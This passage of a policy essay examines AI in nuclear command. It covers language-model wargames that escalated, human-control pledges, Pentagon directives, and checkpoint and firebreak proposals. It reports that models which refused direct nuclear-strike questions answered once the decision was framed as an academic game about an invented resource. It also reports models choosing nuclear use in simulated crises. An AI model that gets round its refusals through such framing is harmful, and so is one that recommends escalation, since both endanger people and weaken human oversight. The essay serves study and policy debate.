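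Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear escalation with wargames, blame the texts that models learn from. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they point out that nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would fight. Payne calls his subject "machine psychology", so he and his critics agree on this more than the headlines about his study suggest.

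League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think the answer may lie in the rules of the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they let AI players set their own goals and describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one of them received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

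The Stanford game offers some support for their suspicion about goals. Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Although the priorities included avoiding escalation, adding them made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often and GPT-4 less likely to recommend holding fire until the president approved. If goals have this much influence, the official who writes a model's instructions may have more control over a crisis than the person who approves each of its recommendations.

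The framing and language of a question can affect a model's answer. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) got all nine of its models to answer by presenting the decision as a move in an academic game over an invented resource called oranium. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in such a test recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

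These percentages are therefore not the probability that a real crisis would escalate. There is no record of nuclear wars to check them against, and neither the people nor the models had anything to lose. League and Dawson add that running one model a thousand times measures its bias very precisely but doesn't correct it. A game gives better evidence about the effect of changing one feature while everything else stays the same.

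League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying separately whether it receives a goal and whether it chooses from a menu. A follow-up could vary the deadline by having human teams play the same crisis with five minutes or an hour for each move, and with or without a last turn after which a loss becomes permanent. That would test whether people escalate because they lack time to think or because they believe they will not get another chance.

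## Where existing rules and new proposals draw the line

The teams in the Stanford game set their own rule for the AI hub, requiring a human order before it fired. Most government rules on machines and weapons draw the line where Enthoven drew it in the 1960s, between nuclear and conventional weapons. They require human control over nuclear use and apply a looser standard to everything else. The official texts hardly address how much time a decision allows, although some outside experts have built proposals around it.

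### Pledges, laws and a directive

The Arms Control Association has collected the promises seven nuclear-armed states have made about human control. The table lists the main American commitments alongside the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, and a draft law described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

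| Rule | Operative words | Decision, rank and weapon covered | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Warning, analysis, decision and launch; "sovereign" decisions; nuclear weapons | Which actions are critical |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | The same steps, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | How well the human must understand the situation |
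| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The final decision; no rank given; nuclear weapons | Warning, analysis and launch |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the president's order; nuclear weapons | Warning and analysis |
| US report to the nuclear non-proliferation conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | As in October 2022 | The phrase "all actions critical to" |
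| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; commanders and operators | What level is appropriate, and any minimum time |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | No AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The launch decision at any rank; nuclear weapons | AI that chooses nuclear targets |

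Other governments chose different words. Britain promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons. China, in its 2025 white paper on arms control, gives humans "the ultimate responsibility" and calls for all relevant weapons to be kept under human control. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. Russia reported in 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. A survey by researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), found no clear official position from Israel or North Korea.

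The texts differ on who must control the use of nuclear weapons. The American texts name the president and Britain's refers to political control, but the Biden–Xi statement and India's text require only a human. A promise like those last two would not have ruled out Savitsky firing B-59's nuclear torpedo in 1962, because a human would have made the decision.

The UN General Assembly has also addressed military AI in non-binding resolutions. In its response to resolution 79/239, Russia accepted human control as "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia is right that the terms are undefined, though the objection also suits a government that wants few restrictions.

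### What "informing" adds

Missile warnings, officers' assessments and advisers' briefings all inform a president's nuclear decision, so a pledge that includes "informing" could keep people involved in the warning and the analysis. A pledge about "the decision to use nuclear weapons" covers only the last step, so a government could hand every earlier step to software without breaking the pledge.

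In most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system, people would have carried out the first and last steps, which arguably satisfies both the Biden–Xi wording and section 1638. But the machine would have determined whether an attack had taken place, without anyone checking the result. Of the American commitments, only those that mention informing the decision to use nuclear weapons would rule that out.

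Those commitments are impossible to keep if read literally, because computers process satellite data before anyone sees it and no person could approve each step. The word "critical" was presumably included to limit the commitments, but Su and colleagues find that governments have not spelled out which actions it covers. Lin asks whether it covers assessing early warning or recommending targets, and how much the commitments would mean if a language model produced everything on the president's screens.

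A workable reading would require a trained officer to compare any AI assessment with the sensor data before the assessment reached the president. Officers made a similar comparison in November 1979 and rejected a false attack warning in less than six minutes. The scope is less certain in the American report of May 2026, which promises a human in the loop for "informing" without mentioning critical actions. That promise could cover every kind of informing, or it could require only one person somewhere in the process.

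Lin also objects that a human in the loop does not guarantee "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09. Su and colleagues, by contrast, describe the directive as setting a lower bar than the nuclear pledge. The pledge requires a person at more of the steps, while the directive requires whoever is there to exercise judgement. A rule that combined them would be stronger than either, since it would cover the officer who assesses a warning and require that the officer have the time and information to disagree.

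Some officials from states without nuclear weapons dislike promises of human control because they fear these make it look legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, this concern led the United States to leave the promise out of the updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI, for which it was seeking other states' support.

### Directive 3000.09 and its unfinished revision

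Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgement. American officials avoid the phrase "in the loop" for conventional weapons because it suggests that somebody interacts with the weapon continuously until impact, which is close to impossible in practice. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of the directive added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials but no major new limits.

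Senior officials must normally review new autonomous weapons twice, but they can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive also exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against time-critical or saturation attacks. This exemption is the clearest case of an official rule using available time as a criterion, and it fits the premise that machines must act where people are too slow.

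The waiver is harder to justify on those grounds. There are months to review a weapon before it enters service, and Patriot's history shows how much depends on decisions made then. Waiving the review speeds up procurement but doesn't give the crew any more time when they later use the weapon.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires annual reviews, putting the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

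The memorandum gives some idea of what the administration wants. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can do that without approving any of the system's actions. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex.

One question for the revision is what counts as a weapon. The directive applies to functions in weapon systems, so it largely excludes software like Maven, which recommends targets to people. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Reviewers would then have a reason to ask how a targeting platform handles out-of-date intelligence, which reportedly contributed to the strike on the school at Minab.

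The Senate draft would write much of the directive into law. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, include fail-safes, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's language would survive in the final act.

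Applying the rules also takes staff and funding. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office. In February 2026 the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts were incomplete as of April. The Pentagon has also asked to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would have that office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

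The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations. If the reviewing offices stay this small, the new command will either wait for its reviews or ask for waivers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

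In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for the AI it uses. He declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Many agencies kept using its Claude models, and in September the dispute was in federal court.

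The democratic argument for Hegseth's position is that voters can hold elected leaders responsible for military decisions but cannot remove a supplier. A force that depends on a model also needs to know that nobody will switch the model off during a war. The June memorandum therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable their AI systems, or substantially change them without the government's knowledge and approval. In favour of Anthropic's position, a developer may know better than its customer where a model is likely to fail. "Any lawful use" also restricts the military only as much as the law does. Directive 3000.09 restricts autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

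A contract that excludes fully autonomous weapons needs a definition of them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on one, and international forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. If a model ranks targets and an officer approves each one after 20 seconds, as reviewers in Gaza reportedly did, the weapon probably doesn't count as fully autonomous. A supplier's exclusion could therefore still allow hurried approval. It would also bind only that supplier, and the memorandum directs agencies to buy from several.

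### Lin's six questions

A checklist that Lin presented in 2025 comes closest to a published ranking of nuclear functions by time. He divides nuclear command into five functions. Force management keeps the weapons safe and under continuous control. Situation monitoring tracks enemy actions, world events and the readiness of a country's own forces. Planning prepares options for nuclear use. Decision-making covers assessment and consultation about using or moving the weapons. Force direction covers preparing, authenticating and sending the resulting orders.

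For each function Lin asks six questions, and every "yes" makes the use of AI there less risky.

| Question | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the stakes relatively low? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Is the commercial world doing it too? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| Does a human have adequate time to review the output? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
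| Can people check the output against the facts? | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Can people separate the AI from the rest of the system? | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Are there ways to limit the worst consequences of failure? | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |
| Lin's total | 6 | About 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Companies already predict when equipment will need maintenance, and mistakes do little harm, so this is an easy case. Targets chosen in advance for a plan can be reviewed, but there may be no time for that during a war. Claims about an enemy's intentions are harder to check than counts of the missiles it has moved.

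Lin offers the table as a strawman to start a discussion. Adding up the answers weights every question equally, which is hard to defend, but the order of the totals is fairly robust. The commercial question is the weakest, since no company does anything much like deciding on nuclear war. Without it, the totals fall to 5 for force management, 4 for planning, about 3 for situation monitoring, 1 for force direction and 0 for decision-making, but the order stays the same.

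Lin answers "no" on whether there is time for review in decision-making and force direction, two of the functions where he considers the stakes high. In his table, the gravest functions have the least time for review, but the argument for ordering decisions by time depends on their having the most.

Situation monitoring is the only function Lin finds to have both high stakes and enough time for a person to review the output, so a human check there is valuable and feasible. The American pledge covers this function through the word "informing." The Biden–Xi statement requires a human for decision-making, where Lin thinks there is too little time to review an AI's output. A leader who has to rely on an AI's advice at that stage depends on whatever checks took place earlier.

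The time available varies within a function, so a single "yes" or "no" is too coarse. Monitoring is continuous, and analysts usually have hours to examine an odd signal, but once an alarm sounds they may have minutes, as Petrov did. Lin's "no" for decision-making is also too general, because it fits a president who plans to launch on warning but not a government that plans to wait for the explosions. Lin insists that AI in nuclear forces can't be judged separately from doctrine, so the time row should have a different answer for each country's plan.

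### Checkpoints and automatic blocks

Lin's checklist helps an official decide where to allow AI. Other proposals are about stopping a system already running. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose mandatory human checkpoints "at defined escalation thresholds", AI outputs that people can interrogate, and logs that auditors can inspect. Both work at the US National Defense University but wrote in a personal capacity.

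Under one proposal, autonomy has five levels. At the lowest, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. In the middle, it carries out limited tasks under human supervision, with fixed points for intervention and required reviews. At the highest, it acts alone in complex environments, and people control it only through design, testing and doctrine. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission, involving people more when the risk is high and allowing more autonomy when time is short.

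They argue for checkpoints because slow procedures used to force commanders to pause and reflect, and AI removes many of those delays. A checkpoint deliberately restores a delay. A checkpoint also fits the evidence from air defence better than a fixed wait, such as the proposed five-second minimum, because it can require a particular piece of information as well as time.

Annett and Giordano do not define the thresholds, which could include the first attack across a border, the first on a base that houses nuclear bombers, and the first that could blind a warning radar. The last two would put the checkpoint in the same place as a firebreak defined by target. Lin's sixth question adds a useful condition. He thinks people can limit the worst failures only if the dangerous conditions are few and recognisable and an independent monitor can intervene. Unlike a border, a command post that secretly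 carries nuclear orders is hard to recognise.

Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes automated firebreaks, in which a machine rather than a person would stop the action. This helps when events move faster than people can react, as the automatic pause in the 2010 stock market crash showed. A designer could also combine human and automated firebreaks by having software block the action until a person lifts the block.

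The launcher standby on Patriot batteries in 2003 worked like this, and it failed because the officer who lifted it did not realise the computer would fire at once. The person at the checkpoint therefore needs to see what will happen next and have the authority to allow it. A block should also apply only to the machines' own actions. If it could stop an order from the president, it would take the human out of the loop for executing that order, and an enemy would have a reason to look for ways to trigger it.

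The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The partners use "firebreak" more broadly, for any specific measure that prevents the worst harms of bringing AI into nuclear operations. They consider the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient. They plan to list possible measures, test them in tabletop exercises based on American forces, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The last step matters because a measure that suits a country with submarines at sea may not suit one that fears losing all its weapons in an hour.

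Su and colleagues suggest that governments could apply stricter standards to riskier uses of AI, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian systems, or require a means of shutting a system down. They also suggest that governments could promise never to put nuclear warheads on uncrewed vehicles and never to use such vehicles against nuclear infrastructure. The second promise would have forbidden Ukraine's drone attacks on Russia's warning radars, but Ukraine might well have refused to make it.

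The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for independent, periodic reviews of everything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement is central. AI may undermine all three assumptions. It may also enter nuclear systems through intelligence analysis or cyber defence, which are well outside the launch process and which a rule about nuclear decisions would not cover.

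A review can take months, which gives people time to exercise judgement. Reviewers can also find problems that no officer could find during an alarm, such as two supposedly independent warning systems that rely on the same model. But software can change between reviews, so reviewers would need to examine major updates as they arrive. That requires the kind of staff that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office lacks.

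### Limits on weapons that shorten warning

All these measures are meant to fit human judgement into the time available. Governments could instead agree on limits that lengthen that time. Lin suggests banning anti-satellite weapons, submarine-launched missiles on unusually low paths, and weapons that strike the ground from orbit. Longer warning might also reduce the pressure to use AI.

The effect of a low path is easy to estimate. For a missile that coasts a distance $R$ after leaving the ground at angle $\theta$, the flight time is roughly

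$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2R\tan\theta}{g}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, the time the engines burn and the curve of the earth, so it gives only an approximate figure. A missile fired from 2,000 km away at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed, takes about 10.6 minutes. At 15 degrees it takes about 5.5 minutes, although it has to travel some 40 per cent faster at the start.

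In this example, a ban on low paths would restore about five minutes, roughly what the fastest plausible AI assessment would save, without requiring anyone to trust new software. That would still not be enough for launch on warning. Detection, assessment and launch take 9 to 14 minutes by the earlier estimates, so a president facing a missile with a 10.6-minute flight would have less than two minutes to decide at best.

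Keeping missile submarines farther away would also increase warning time. Flight time grows with the square root of distance, so a launch from 4,000 km away would leave about 15 minutes of warning by the same formula. But countries would find it hard to agree to keep their submarines that far from each other's coasts, because the submarines survive by hiding and no navy would reveal where they are. A ban on testing missiles on low paths would be much easier to monitor, since other countries' satellites and radars can follow a test flight.

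Changing plans for using nuclear weapons would gain more time than any of these limits. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Su and colleagues find that states with plans to launch on warning or under attack have, if anything, become more attached to those plans. Limits on missile paths may be more realistic because they don't require any government to change its doctrine.

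### Whether anyone could verify an agreement

Lin thinks verifiable agreements on AI in nuclear command are unlikely because civilian companies drive the technology, Russia and Western countries disagree about what counts as AI, and inspectors could not confirm what software a command system runs. Even if inspectors had full access to a system, its operators could change the software after they left.

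Perry World House considers some of the obstacles overstated. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would not become obsolete within months, however fast the models improve. Commercial development may even help, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public and negotiators could refer to them. These are good replies to the worry that AI changes too quickly to regulate, but they do less to answer Lin, since a public testing standard does not show whether a secret command centre has followed it.

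An alternative is to regulate behaviour the other side can see. Su and colleagues point to two US-Soviet agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. The 1972 agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, and a captain could tell whether the other ship obeyed them. A modern version might require uncrewed vessels to stay a certain distance from the other side's warships. Nobody would have to inspect the software, because a vessel that came too close would break the rule whether a person or a program was steering.

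Some safeguards benefit a government even if it adopts them alone, so it doesn't need to verify that its rivals have done the same. If an American officer compares an AI warning with the raw sensor data, the check protects the United States from a false alarm even if Russia has no such officer. The independent audits and regular reports by military officials that Kimball also recommends would then mainly show the government whether its own forces perform the check.

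This is a poor time to seek anything more ambitious. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended in May without a consensus document. But Perry World House thinks AI may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear issues, because governments are already worried about it and have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own.

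### The cost in speed

The other main objection is that human checks slow a force down while its enemy speeds up. In the June memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that delayed the adoption of AI, and describes competitors who use AI with little regard for human oversight. A commander who has to wait for permission may lose to a less careful opponent.

A checkpoint with few and clear thresholds need not slow a whole campaign, because the delay depends on how often it applies. The American campaign in Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. Suppose, for illustration, that in some future war one target in 50 could affect an opponent's nuclear forces, and that leaders need ten minutes for each. They would have to approve about seven targets a day, which would take 70 minutes in all, and the other 333 attacks would go ahead without delay.

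Of those seven targets, the wait would matter mainly for mobile launchers. Annett and Giordano would allow more autonomy in time-sensitive operations and require more human involvement in high-risk ones, but they don't say which principle takes priority when an operation is both.

A mobile launcher that may carry either conventional or nuclear missiles raises both the need for speed and the risk of escalation. If the rule gives priority to speed, it removes the checkpoint for one of the targets most likely to set off a nuclear response when attacked. If it gives priority to the risk of escalation, the launcher may fire before leaders answer the request to attack, harming the people it hits. Commanders could reduce that risk by asking leaders, before anyone has found a launcher, which kinds they may attack and in what circumstances. Leaders would have time to think, but they would have to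 decide without knowing what else the enemy would be doing on the day of the attack.
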